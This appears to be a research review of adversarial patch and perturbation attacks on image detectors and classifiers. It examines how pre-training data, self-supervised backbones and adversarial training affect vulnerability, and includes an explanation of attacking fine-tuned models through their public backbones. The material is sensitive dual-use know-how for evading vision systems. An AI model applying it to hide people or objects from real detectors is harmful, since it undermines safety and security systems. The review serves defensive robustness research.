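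Even the detectors in pairs with "no shared data" probably both started from weights trained on COCO. Manasut and colleagues chose these YOLO versions partly because COCO-trained weights were available, and they describe their training as transfer learning. If all 42 detectors started from COCO weights, the study compares different fine-tuning data on top of the same pre-training. The drops were still small, so a shared pre-training dataset was not enough for this attack to transfer well.

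### What a shared public backbone gives an attacker

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) measures how much an attacker gains from knowing the public weights from which a secret model was fine-tuned. It studies image classifiers under l∞ perturbations, not detectors or patches.

Researchers fine-tuned 21 public backbones, most of them pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, on four classification datasets, producing 352 models. For some models they froze the backbone and trained only one or three new layers on top, and for others they trained all the weights. They then ran about 20,000 attacks between models with the same backbone, varying how much the attacker knew about the target's fine-tuning.

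Their simplest attack uses only the public backbone. If $f(x)$ is the list of features that the backbone computes for an image $x$, the attacker looks for a changed image $\tilde{x}$ whose features point in as different a direction as possible:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; 1 - \cos\left(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\right) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The quantity is 0 when the two lists of features point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The attacker starts with a small random change, computes the gradient of this quantity, and moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that increases it. The attacker then cuts any change larger than $\epsilon$ back to that limit and repeats the process. The attacker needs no labels and no knowledge of the layers the developer added. If the features are wrong, those layers will probably give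 a wrong answer whatever task they were trained for.

This attack came close to white-box success rates and beat most attacks that used a separately fine-tuned substitute model. In another test, Arakelyan and colleagues compared two attackers. One knew the dataset and every detail of the fine-tuning method but not the target's weights, so it trained a substitute from the same backbone. The other had only the backbone's public weights, and its attacks were at least as successful on average.

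Arakelyan and colleagues also write that their attack beats strong black-box methods, but this comparison is less convincing because they allowed the black-box attack only 10 queries per image. By their own account, such methods typically need between 1,000 and 100,000.

Attacks made on substitute models worked almost as well as white-box attacks when the developer had frozen the target's backbone, but much less well when the developer had fine-tuned all the weights. This is expected, because a frozen backbone is identical to the one the attacker downloaded. The attack on the backbone alone remained effective in both cases.

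An attacker could use the same approach against a detector by optimizing a patch to disturb the features of a public ImageNet backbone. This may work less well than it does against classifiers, because detection training can change the backbone considerably and a patch has to work on many images while changing only a small part of each. However, Wu and colleagues' patches still worked on three of four detectors after retraining, and the retrained detectors may have had the same ImageNet backbone as the originals. The risk is probably greatest for a company that downloads a COCO detector, freezes its backbone and trains only the head on its own images, because the attacker already has most of that network.

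## Why might pre-training make a detector more or less vulnerable?

Pre-training could make a detector easier to fool if the detector inherits fragile features from its backbone. Even a robust backbone might lose its robustness during fine-tuning. The objects and colours in the training images could also influence which attacks work. But a larger and more varied dataset might produce features that make the detector harder to fool. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and small changes to the whole image, not from patches on detectors.

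### What non-robust features are

A classifier can tell cats from dogs by ear shape and by faint textures that are slightly more common in photographs of one animal than of the other. A tiny change to the pixels can reverse the texture while leaving the ear shape intact. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) calls such patterns non-robust features. They predict the label, so a network that uses them is more accurate on ordinary photographs. The paper argues that many attacks work by changing these features, and that attacks transfer between models because models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features.

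Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, use a simplified model that shows how weak clues can add up to an accurate but fragile classifier. Let $y$ be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and suppose that a network averages $d$ clues, each only slightly related to the answer:

$$x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi(\eta\sqrt{d})$$

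Here $\eta$ is the strength of each clue and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\eta$ is 0.0233, a single clue is right 51 per cent of the time, but the average of 10,000 clues is right 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who shifts every clue by 0.0466 towards the wrong answer, a small fraction of each clue's normal variation, reduces the accuracy of the average to 1 per cent.

### Do fine-tuned networks inherit these features?

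Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, compared ResNet-18 classifiers fine-tuned from ImageNet weights with others trained from scratch, meaning from random weights. They used six public datasets and one of their own, Alphabet, which contains noisy pictures of the 26 letters. Their main attack, PGD, changes an image in ten gradient steps. No pixel value could move by more than 0.5, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They also tried AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, with the same limit. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

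| Dataset | From scratch, clean | From scratch, PGD | From scratch, AutoAttack | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, PGD | Fine-tuned, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62 | 40.23 | 5.61 | 89.78 | 15.70 | 1.04 |
| NICO | 81.29 | 53.45 | 13.06 | 94.27 | 28.33 | 5.57 |
| Flowers | 61.29 | 55.96 | 3.48 | 91.98 | 27.86 | 11.35 |
| Cars | 74.54 | 53.61 | 3.46 | 81.25 | 18.57 | 2.46 |
| Food | 74.52 | 28.24 | 2.45 | 78.93 | 22.30 | 0.20 |
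| CIFAR-10 | 95.44 | 57.33 | 18.61 | 95.54 | 1.34 | 0.41 |
| Alphabet | 100.00 | 99.92 | 99.69 | 99.94 | 2.90 | 0.00 |

Under PGD, the fine-tuned networks were less accurate on all seven datasets, although most were more accurate on clean images. Networks with a frozen backbone did even worse, at 0 to 10 per cent accuracy.

The gap looks much smaller under AutoAttack. On five of the seven datasets, the networks trained from scratch also lost nearly all their accuracy, and on Flowers the fine-tuned network did better. PGD evidently missed many of the changes that could fool the networks trained from scratch, so it exaggerated their advantage. Pre-training most clearly made the network more fragile on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, where it barely changed clean accuracy.

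To find the source of the weakness, Zhang and colleagues computed universal perturbations, which are single patterns that push most images towards a chosen class when added to them. For the Alphabet network trained from scratch, the pattern for "A" contained visible edges of the letter. For the fine-tuned network, the pattern looked like noise, yet the network classified it on its own as an "A" with 100 per cent confidence. This pattern already worked at the start of fine-tuning, before the network could have learned much from the letters. In another test, patterns computed using only the ImageNet network clearly lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but hardly affected those trained from scratch.

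There is good evidence that fine-tuned networks inherit specific weaknesses from the pre-trained networks they start from. Arakelyan and colleagues' attack on public backbones relies on this effect, and *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports that attacks computed on a pre-trained network also fooled classifiers built on it for other datasets. This evidence doesn't prove that pre-training makes a network weaker overall, because a network trained from scratch has weaknesses of its own, which a pattern computed on a different network would probably miss.

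Zhang and colleagues also varied the pre-training data. They pre-trained one network on ten animal classes from ImageNet and another on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images each, and fine-tuned both on Pets. The ImageNet version was more accurate on clean images (75.91 per cent, compared with 62.85) but less accurate under attack (17.03, compared with 26.49). The results on NICO followed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a source dataset with richer content improves accuracy but is more likely to pass on fragile features. However, CIFAR-10's images are only 32 pixels wide, so the difference in resolution could also explain the result.

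Like a universal perturbation, a patch is a single pattern that has to work on many images, so weaknesses inherited from pre-training may matter more for patches than for attacks computed separately for each image. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested eight ResNet-50 networks, seven of which had learned from ImageNet without labels. They compared how much accuracy each network lost under attack on ImageNet with how much it lost after full fine-tuning on other datasets. The correlation was 0.93 for universal perturbations and 0.36 for per-image attacks. Fine-tuning thus seems to leave weakness to universal perturbations largely in place, although eight networks are a small sample and the perturbations covered the whole image.

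### What happens to robustness during fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can also add new weaknesses. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues took a transformer pre-trained on 14 million ImageNet images and measured its robustness repeatedly while fine-tuning it. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, accuracy under a very small l∞ perturbation rose to about 25 per cent after about 400 steps, then fell to about 10 per cent. Accuracy on unperturbed images meanwhile rose to about 90 per cent.

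They attribute the fall to non-robust features learned from the new dataset, whereas Zhang and colleagues attribute it to features learned from the old one. Both may be right, since a network can keep some non-robust features from the old dataset and learn others from the new one. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues didn't train any networks from scratch for comparison, so we can't tell from their curves whether pre-training helped or harmed the finished network.

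If the backbone is robust to begin with, fine-tuning might erase that robustness. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested this on detectors, but with ordinary image distortions such as noise, blur and snow instead of adversarial attacks. They took two ResNet-50 backbones hardened with altered images during ImageNet training, one by a method called ANT and the other by a combination of two methods, DeepAug and AugMix. For comparison, they used an ordinary ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a transformer of similar size with no hardening. They first froze each backbone and trained a Mask R-CNN detector on COCO. The table shows how much of its AP each detector lost on distorted images, in per cent:

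| Backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital distortions | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 36.09 | 44.00 | 21.17 | 17.59 |
| ResNet-50 with ANT | 21.90 | 39.25 | 17.70 | 16.22 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAug and AugMix | 16.39 | 29.25 | 15.49 | 11.27 |
| Ordinary Swin-T | 18.01 | 38.18 | 17.90 | 10.12 |

When Yamada and Otani fine-tuned the whole network instead, the hardened backbones still did better than the ordinary ResNet-50, but Swin-T lost the least. On CIFAR-10 classification, however, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust. Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in the weights but not robustness that comes from the architecture. A lower learning rate preserved more of the robustness but reduced accuracy on clean images.

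They also fine-tuned four adversarially trained ResNet-50s for COCO, and concluded that adversarial training on ImageNet does not help robustness carry over to new tasks. Their results support a narrower claim, that robustness to distortions on ImageNet poorly predicted robustness to distortions on COCO. The network with the weakest adversarial training was the most robust to distorted ImageNet images, but after fine-tuning it lost the largest share of its score on distorted COCO images. They did not attack any of the detectors, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial robustness survived.

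In classifiers, robustness gained in pre-training often survives fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an adversarially trained ImageNet network on Pets, its accuracy under PGD attack was 75.44 per cent, compared with 15.70 per cent for a normally trained network. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) also concludes that robust features can transfer through fine-tuning.

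### Do the objects and colours in COCO matter?

Schack and colleagues suggest that the contents of COCO affect which objects a patch can hide. The dataset has more than 250,000 labelled people, about 25,000 each of bottles and cups, and only about 5,000 tennis rackets. In their indoor tests, they needed a patch 11 centimetres wide to hide the racket, compared with 7 centimetres for the other objects, probably because of the uneven class sizes, they thought. They also suggest that patches may fail under certain coloured lights because COCO's images are mostly yellow and green, with no red or violet ones.

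Both ideas are conjectures, because Schack and colleagues did not train detectors on different data. Their measurements also fit the ideas poorly. The small patch hid the bottle and the cup more completely than the person, even though people are ten times as common in COCO. A tennis racket is also larger than a cup, so a small patch covers a smaller share of it.

The colours don't follow a consistent pattern either. The patch for YOLOv3 failed under blue and violet light, while the one for YOLOv5 was least effective mainly under red and pink light. Both patches were computed from COCO images, so if the dataset's colours were the main cause, the two should have failed under similar lights. Coloured light also changes a printed patch's contrast, regardless of the detector's training data. The colours in COCO might also have influenced the patches instead of the detectors.

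Saha and colleagues trained a detector on objects in unfamiliar surroundings. Their test is better evidence that the content of training images matters, but it did not involve class sizes or colours.

### Could more data make a detector harder to fool?

A larger dataset shows each object in more settings, so a network might rely less on clues that work in only some of them. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered test images, for example by changing the colours, overlaying geometric shapes or adding noise, and counted how often a previously correct answer became wrong. This error rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data.

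However, larger networks are usually trained on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, ten times more data lowered the error rate by only 0.46 points, while a network ten times larger lowered it by 12.5. At that rate, going from the smallest dataset in the study to the largest would lower the error rate by only about 2 points. The most robust network was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and networks trained on about 155 times as many came close but did no better. Selection may therefore matter more than quantity, although these networks also differed in training methods. None of the tests used gradients to search for a network's weaknesses, as a patch attacker would.

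*ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) tested patches on classifiers rather than detectors. It used three older networks to compute ten patches, each covering about 5 per cent of an image, and tried them on 127 networks. In a detailed comparison, two of the three networks trained on extra data lost only 8 and 11 per cent of their accuracy, compared with 27 to 41 per cent for three ordinary networks. But the third lost 31 per cent, so extra data alone was not enough to limit the loss. Because the patches were not computed for the networks under test, the comparison may also have favoured networks that differed most from the three used to make the patches.

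*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that transformers were less robust to adversarial attacks when trained on a larger dataset. More data may therefore help a model handle ordinary changes in an image without helping it resist an attacker who searches for the most damaging one.

### Why might these results not apply to patches on detectors?

In the example with 10,000 clues, the attacker shifted every clue by 0.0466. A patch that affected only 500 of them would have to shift each by 0.93 to move the average as far. An l∞ attacker could not make such a large change, but a patch attacker might. A network that ignores tiny changes can therefore still be vulnerable to a patch.

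A patch may work without exploiting non-robust features. Brown and colleagues' sticker looked like a toaster, and one of Thys and colleagues' patches looked like a teddy bear, so these patches probably exploited features that people recognize too. Pre-training that makes a network rely less on faint textures would not necessarily stop them.

The protection can be far from complete. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, three adversarially trained classifiers lost 21 to 28 per cent of their accuracy under the patches, only somewhat less than the ordinary networks. The patches rarely made them choose the attacker's intended class but caused many other errors. Any error may be enough for a hiding attack if it stops the detector from reporting the person.

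Detectors differ from classifiers in other ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect of pre-training. Detection training changes the backbone and adds new layers, and a hiding patch must suppress every candidate box for an object. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches not optimized for detectors reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO only from 36.88 to 33.62. A weakness that makes a classifier fail may therefore do little harm to a detector, although patches optimized for the detector would probably have worked better. Çağatan and colleagues likewise found that backbones that were robust as classifiers did not necessarily make robust detectors.

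## What happens when the same detector starts from different pre-trained weights?

Çağatan and colleagues built the same detector from eight backbones, all pre-trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and computed new patches for each detector. On INRIA, the best patches left all eight detectors nearly useless. On COCO, the detector whose backbone had learned from labels lost the largest share of its accuracy. No one appears to have published a study that varies the pre-training images and then measures patch attacks on the finished detectors.

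### What "different pre-training" can mean

Developers can change the pre-training images, for example by replacing ImageNet with a larger collection from the web. They can keep the images but drop the labels, which also requires a different training objective. They can skip pre-training and start from random weights. They can also use adversarial training to make the backbone more robust, as Li and colleagues did. With any of these weights, they can then freeze the backbone or fine-tune it.

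Several aspects of pre-training tend to change at once. Web photographs rarely come with class labels, so a developer who switches to them usually switches to a different training objective too. If the new detector is harder to fool, either change could be the reason.

Pre-training without labels is called self-supervised learning. The methods in this comparison make two altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and train the network to produce similar features for both. A network could do this by giving every image the same features, so each method must prevent that. SimCLR and MoCo v3 push the features of different photographs apart. BYOL and DINO train one network to match the output of a second, slowly changing copy of itself. SwAV sorts the images into clusters. Barlow Twins and VICReg discourage different feature values from carrying the same information.

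### Eight backbones in one detector

Çağatan and colleagues took public ResNet-50 backbones trained with these seven methods, plus one trained with labels. All eight were pre-trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images. They built a Faster R-CNN around each backbone and trained it on INRIA or COCO. They tried both frozen and fine-tuned backbones on INRIA, but only frozen ones on COCO. INRIA has 614 training images, so the detectors trained on it had far fewer examples of people than the COCO-trained detectors in most patch studies.

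They attacked the detectors with T-SEA, the method by Huang and colleagues. It places a patch in the centre of each detected person and lowers the detector's average confidence. To keep the patch from depending on particular images or on details of one network, T-SEA adds random variation during the optimization. It crops, recolours and rotates the images slightly, covers part of the patch with a grey square, and varies the network itself. A ResNet consists of blocks that each add a correction $F(z)$ to their input $z$. T-SEA changes the size of this correction at random:

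$$z' = z + (\beta + \alpha - \alpha\beta)\,F(z)$$

Here $\beta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 2. If $\beta$ is 1, the bracket equals 1 and the block works as usual. If $\beta$ is 0, the bracket equals $\alpha$, so the correction can be anything from zero to twice its usual size. The patch therefore has to work on many slightly different versions of the detector.

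Çağatan and colleagues ran the attack with seven different optimizers and averaged the results. The table shows mAP without a patch, the average mAP under the seven attacks, and the percentage lost:

| Backbone | INRIA, frozen | INRIA, fine-tuned | COCO, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 87.7 → 18.0 (79%) | 86.5 → 9.9 (89%) | 37.0 → 12.3 (67%) |
| Barlow Twins | 88.4 → 21.9 (75%) | 89.1 → 21.5 (76%) | 37.9 → 18.8 (50%) |
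| BYOL | 87.4 → 17.1 (80%) | 89.0 → 19.9 (78%) | 39.5 → 17.9 (55%) |
| DINO | 87.6 → 22.0 (75%) | 89.7 → 18.7 (79%) | 38.6 → 16.3 (58%) |
| MoCo v3 | 87.4 → 18.4 (79%) | 89.7 → 21.7 (76%) | 40.5 → 17.9 (56%) |
| SimCLR | 87.7 → 13.1 (85%) | 88.2 → 14.6 (83%) | 32.2 → 12.8 (60%) |
| SwAV | 86.6 → 20.5 (76%) | 88.6 → 22.7 (74%) | 38.5 → 16.9 (56%) |
| VICReg | 88.4 → 14.0 (84%) | 89.5 → 16.7 (81%) | 38.6 → 16.5 (57%) |

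The paper's main text gives the supervised detector with a frozen backbone a clean score of 86.1 on INRIA, while the supplement gives 87.67. The drop is about 79 per cent with either score. The paper also lists a drop of 72 per cent for the fine-tuned SwAV detector, but the drop calculated from its scores is 74 per cent.

With frozen backbones on INRIA, the supervised detector scored 18.0 and the seven self-supervised ones averaged 18.1. With fine-tuned backbones, the supervised detector came last, at 9.9 compared with an average of 19.4. It also came last on COCO, at 12.3 compared with 16.7.

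### Why the average is misleading

The seven optimizers were far from equally good at producing patches. This table shows the lowest and highest mAP among the eight detectors for each one:

| Optimizer | INRIA, frozen | INRIA, fine-tuned | COCO, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optim | 0.4 to 4.0 | 1.1 to 6.2 | 9.1 to 18.6 |
| Adam | 0.7 to 4.7 | 1.3 to 7.5 | 9.1 to 19.2 |
| Nesterov | 0.6 to 2.8 | 1.3 to 5.2 | 9.1 to 16.6 |
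| SGD | 1.0 to 9.4 | 2.4 to 20.2 | 9.2 to 21.7 |
| MIM | 2.7 to 11.4 | 1.9 to 26.2 | 13.0 to 21.1 |
| BIM | 6.8 to 54.9 | 1.8 to 40.8 | 13.1 to 21.0 |
| PGD | 74.7 to 83.1 | 57.8 to 84.6 | 14.2 to 22.2 |

The PGD patches barely worked on INRIA. The detectors with frozen backbones kept 85 to 94 per cent of their clean score, whereas a plain grey patch left Faster R-CNN with only 62 per cent in Huang and colleagues' test. Yet when Huang and colleagues used PGD with T-SEA against YOLOv5, mAP fell to 1.60, about as low as with their other optimizers. The settings, such as the step size, therefore probably did not suit the new detectors.

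These failed attacks make up most of the average scores. For the supervised detector with a frozen backbone, PGD and BIM contribute 94 per cent of the average score of 18.0 and account for the whole difference between that score and the 9.9 with a fine-tuned backbone. With the other five optimizers, the fine-tuned detector did very slightly better.

An attacker who tries seven optimizers will use the patch that works best. The lowest of the seven scores is therefore a better measure of how vulnerable each detector is:

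| Backbone | INRIA, frozen | INRIA, fine-tuned | COCO, frozen | Share of clean COCO score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.56 | 1.32 | 9.06 | 24% |
| Barlow Twins | 1.75 | 2.34 | 15.76 | 42% |
| BYOL | 0.64 | 1.49 | 16.36 | 41% |
| DINO | 0.97 | 1.31 | 11.05 | 29% |
| MoCo v3 | 2.03 | 4.87 | 15.31 | 38% |
| SimCLR | 0.75 | 1.06 | 11.67 | 36% |
| SwAV | 1.10 | 4.27 | 13.80 | 36% |
| VICReg | 0.39 | 1.42 | 13.44 | 35% |

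On INRIA, the patches reduced every detector's mAP to below 5 points. Fine-tuning the backbone raised the score in all eight cases, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that classifiers with frozen backbones were the most fragile. But the gains were between 0.3 and 3.2 points, too small to make any of the detectors useful in practice.

The detectors differed more on COCO, where the supervised one kept 24 per cent of its score and the others kept 29 to 42 per cent. However, Çağatan and colleagues report no control patch, so some of these losses may come from the patches covering the objects. The PGD results hint that covering accounts for a large share. If PGD produced equally poor patches on COCO, most of the detectors lost nearly half of their score to covering alone. Measured from their PGD scores instead of their clean ones, DINO and the supervised detector each lost 10.6 points to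 their best patches, while Barlow Twins lost only 5.3.

### Does learning without labels help?

Çağatan and colleagues interpret these results in two ways that are hard to reconcile. When discussing the detection tests, they describe the supervised model as consistently weak and suggest that self-supervised pre-training makes detectors more robust. Elsewhere they write that all the models are similarly vulnerable in detection, whatever their pre-training, perhaps because the detector's architecture matters more than the backbone.

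The INRIA results support the view that all the models are similarly vulnerable. The supervised detector ranked in the middle of the group with a frozen backbone. With a fine-tuned one it ranked last, but not when only the best patches were counted. The COCO results are some evidence that self-supervision helps, because the supervised detector had the lowest score with five of the seven optimizers. But only one backbone was supervised, and it would have a one in eight chance of coming last even if labels made no difference.

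The suggestion that architecture matters more than the backbone's weights also goes beyond the evidence. Changing the weights had little effect, but every detector tested was a Faster R-CNN, so the experiment can't show whether changing the architecture would have a larger effect.

Even if the COCO result is real, training without labels may not be the cause. Developers usually train self-supervised networks for longer, and the methods also differ in how they alter the images and in the extra layers they use during training. Çağatan and colleagues studied some of these factors in ImageNet classifiers, using universal perturbations. MoCo v3's average accuracy under these attacks rose from 41 per cent after 100 rounds of training to 48 per cent after 1,000.

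Changes in the method had a much larger effect. The original MoCo lost 77 per cent of its accuracy under universal perturbations, version 2 lost 39 per cent and version 3 lost 36 per cent. All three learned from ImageNet without labels. The supervised network lost 50 per cent, so it was much more robust than the original MoCo but less robust than versions 2 and 3. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in version 2 to a projector, an extra set of layers on top of the backbone during pre-training.

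MoCo v3 lost the least accuracy on ImageNet but was unremarkable in the detection tests. Across the eight backbones, the correlation between the drop in ImageNet accuracy and the average drop in detection performance with a frozen backbone is about −0.3 on INRIA and 0.5 on COCO. With only eight networks, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. In a segmentation test, where the model labels every pixel of a street scene, the supervised backbone lost the smallest share of its score.

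The team may have tested the same weights under the names Barlow Twins and VICReg. On 16 of the 18 attacks that computed a separate change for each ImageNet image, their accuracies agree to within 0.05 percentage points, and two separately trained networks would hardly ever match so closely. If the detection tests also used the same weights for both, the gap between 21.9 and 14.0 on INRIA is due to chance in training and patch optimization, yet it is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst of all eight backbones.

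### Four vision transformers

The closest thing to a comparison of pre-training datasets under patch attack uses image classifiers, not detectors. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four public transformers of the same size to decide whether a picture shows a person. They cut 25,000 pictures out of COCO, trained on 20,000, and froze the first eight of each network's twelve main layers. They then optimized patches against the classifiers while simulating creases in clothing, and pasted the patches at random positions. The success rate is the share of pictures of people in which the classifier missed the person.

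| Model | Pre-training, as described in the study | Accuracy without patch | Success rate of patch | Optimization steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google ViT (21k) | ImageNet-21k, with labels | 99.40% | 40.04% | 3,024 |
| Google ViT | ImageNet-1k, with labels | 99.40% | 66.40% | 4,015 |
| DINO | ImageNet-1k, without labels | 95.80% | 99.97% | 3,039 |
| DINOv3 | newer method, without labels | 94.20% | 65.17% | 5,328 |

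Google pre-trained both of its models on ImageNet-21k, the full ImageNet collection, and then trained the second one further on ImageNet-1k. The difference between 40 and 66 per cent therefore reflects the extra training, if it reflects pre-training at all. Cools and colleagues conclude from the two models that a larger and more varied pre-training dataset makes a network more resilient to patches, but this comparison can't show the effect of training on more images.

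The number of optimization steps also varied, and the model that seemed most robust was tested against the patch optimized for the fewest steps. The patches covered 30 to 60 per cent of the picture, enough to hide much of a person regardless of their pattern. Cools and colleagues leave the comparison with ordinary patches and random noise to future work, so it's unclear how much of the attacks' success came from the computed pattern.

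DINO's failure is harder to dismiss because its attack success rate, 99.97 per cent, is so much higher than the others. This is the opposite of the pattern on COCO, where the supervised backbone was the weakest. In Çağatan and colleagues' classification tests, too, DINO did better: a DINO transformer of the same size lost only 38 per cent of its accuracy under universal perturbations, less than the DINO ResNet-50 did. So a training objective that looks robust in one test may fail badly in another.

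In one example, a patch computed on the first Google model lowered the second model's confidence score for a person from 99 to 30 per cent. The models' shared pre-training may have helped the patch transfer, but one picture is not enough to establish that. Cools and colleagues also set out to study CLIP, a model trained on photographs and their captions, but they report no results for it.

### Other datasets and random weights

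No patch tests on detectors seem to compare ImageNet-1k with ImageNet-21k, COCO, Objects365 (a larger detection dataset), web-scale collections or synthetic images as pre-training data while keeping everything else the same. None seem to compare pre-trained with random starting weights either. Wu and colleagues retrained their detectors but did not specify the starting weights.

Large benchmarks don't isolate the effect of pre-trained weights, because the detectors they compare, such as the 48 that Lian and colleagues tested, also differ in other ways. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes detectors pre-trained on images with text. These would be useful for studying web-scale data, but such detectors usually also differ from older ones in design, for example by adding a text encoder.

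Some evidence on larger datasets comes from attacks that change the whole image. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes DINOv2, a family of backbones pre-trained on 142 million selected images, as "extremely vulnerable" to attacks that disturb its features, similar to Arakelyan and colleagues' attack on public backbones. A large, carefully chosen dataset is evidently not enough to prevent such attacks, but we can't tell from this whether the same network would have been weaker after training on ImageNet.

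*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) compares starting weights more directly, but for classifiers that are then adversarially trained. Networks that started from ordinary ImageNet-1k weights were more accurate than those that started from random weights, both on clean images and under l∞ attack. Starting from ImageNet-21k weights brought no additional benefit. Zhang and colleagues had found that networks starting from random weights were more accurate under PGD, but they fine-tuned their networks without adversarial training. The effect of pre-training on robustness may therefore depend on the training that follows it.

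The missing experiments on detectors are feasible. According to *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019), a team led by Kaiming He trained standard detectors on COCO from random weights and got competitive accuracy just by training for longer, even with a tenth of the training data. Changing the backbone's weights while keeping the rest of the detector the same is also routine. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) did this on PASCAL VOC and COCO, and found that detectors were more accurate when they started from adversarially trained ImageNet weights than from ordinary ones. That comparison measured accuracy on ordinary images, but the same detectors could also have been tested against patches.

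## Does adversarial training protect detectors, and does it need a robust backbone?

Adversarial training makes detectors much harder to fool, but they still lose accuracy under attack. Starting from a robust backbone clearly helps against l∞ perturbations. There is much less evidence about patches. In the closest available comparison, a robust backbone barely helped against an ordinary patch but helped a lot against one kind of adversarial clothing.

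### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training first changes each training image to raise the detector's loss as far as possible, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_d(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ are the weights, $x$ is an image, $y$ contains its true boxes and labels, and $L_d$ is the detection loss, the sum of the label and box errors. Developers approximate the inner maximum, which is the attacker's part, with a few gradient steps on the pixels because it can't be computed exactly. The outer minimum, the developer's part, selects weights that do well in the worst case, even if other weights would do better on ordinary images, so adversarially trained detectors usually lose some clean accuracy.

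To train against patches instead, developers use a mask $M$ to confine the change to the patch:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta_p \odot M\|_\infty \le \beta} L_d(f_\theta(x+\delta_p \odot M),\, y)\right]$$

The limit $\beta$ is much larger than $\epsilon$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a $\beta$ of 1 allows any colour.

This formula gives every image its own patch, whereas a printed patch has to work on all images. For a printed patch, the maximum belongs outside the average:

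$$\min_\theta \; \max_P \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L_d(f_\theta(A(x,P)),\, y)\right]$$

$A(x,P)$ is the image $x$ with the patch $P$ pasted onto it. In theory, separate patches are the harder test, because the attacker can adapt each one to its image. In practice, a few gradient steps on one image may produce a much weaker patch than a long optimization over thousands of images. But the best single patch for all images changes whenever the weights change, and repeating the long optimization after every training step would take far too long.

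### Early training against patches

Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, avoided the repeated optimization by training a generator to produce the patches. The generator turns random numbers and a class label into a patch meant to make the detector report an object of that class, so the detector is trained against appearing attacks. Training alternates between the generator, which learns to produce better patches, and the detector, which learns to ignore them. The detectors had already received ordinary training on COCO.

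Patches optimized pixel by pixel lowered the mAP of an ordinary Faster R-CNN to 3.86, compared with 35.11 for patches of random noise. After the new training, the detector scored 33.06 on the same adversarial patches, and its accuracy on clean images hardly changed. But when Gittings and colleagues computed new patches against the trained detector, its mAP fell to 5.63. Their most robust detector, a Mask R-CNN with a larger backbone, scored 14.89 in this test.

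The training would therefore help mainly against an attacker who has only the public COCO weights. Even this protection depended on the patch's style, since patches with smoother, more natural textures, also computed on the original weights, still reduced the trained Faster R-CNN to 9.71. Gittings and colleagues suspect their generator did not produce enough different patches.

Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, keep a collection of patches and update it as the model learns. For each training image, the method picks a stored patch $\Xi$, improves it with a few gradient steps to get $\xi$, and trains the model on the image with $\xi$ pasted in. It then moves the stored patch part of the way towards the improved one:

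$$\Xi_{\text{new}} = (1-\sigma)\,\Xi + \sigma\,\xi$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$, the value used for classifiers, a stored pixel of 0.40 that the attack raises to 0.80 is saved as 0.50. The model changes only slightly from one training step to the next, so the stored patches stay almost up to date. Each patch also has its own target class and step size, which keeps the patches from all becoming alike.

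The method was tested on a YOLOv3 traffic-light detector, with patches that covered 0.45 per cent of the image and were computed separately for each trained detector. The patches reduced the ordinary detector's mAP from 0.41 to 0.09, but the best adversarially trained detector still reached 0.38. The ordinary detector's recall fell much less, from 0.47 to 0.37, so most of the drop in its mAP came from false detections of traffic lights. The result is therefore stronger evidence about appearing attacks than about hiding attacks.

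Metzen and colleagues' tests on small photographs from 200 ImageNet classes show that evaluating a defence against only one kind of patch can be misleading. An older method that trains against a single, constantly updated patch reached 41 per cent accuracy when the attacker's patch started as random noise. Accuracy was only 9 per cent when the patch started as a piece of a photograph, because the model had learned to resist one family of patches. Their own method kept at least 53 per cent accuracy under all four attacks they tried.

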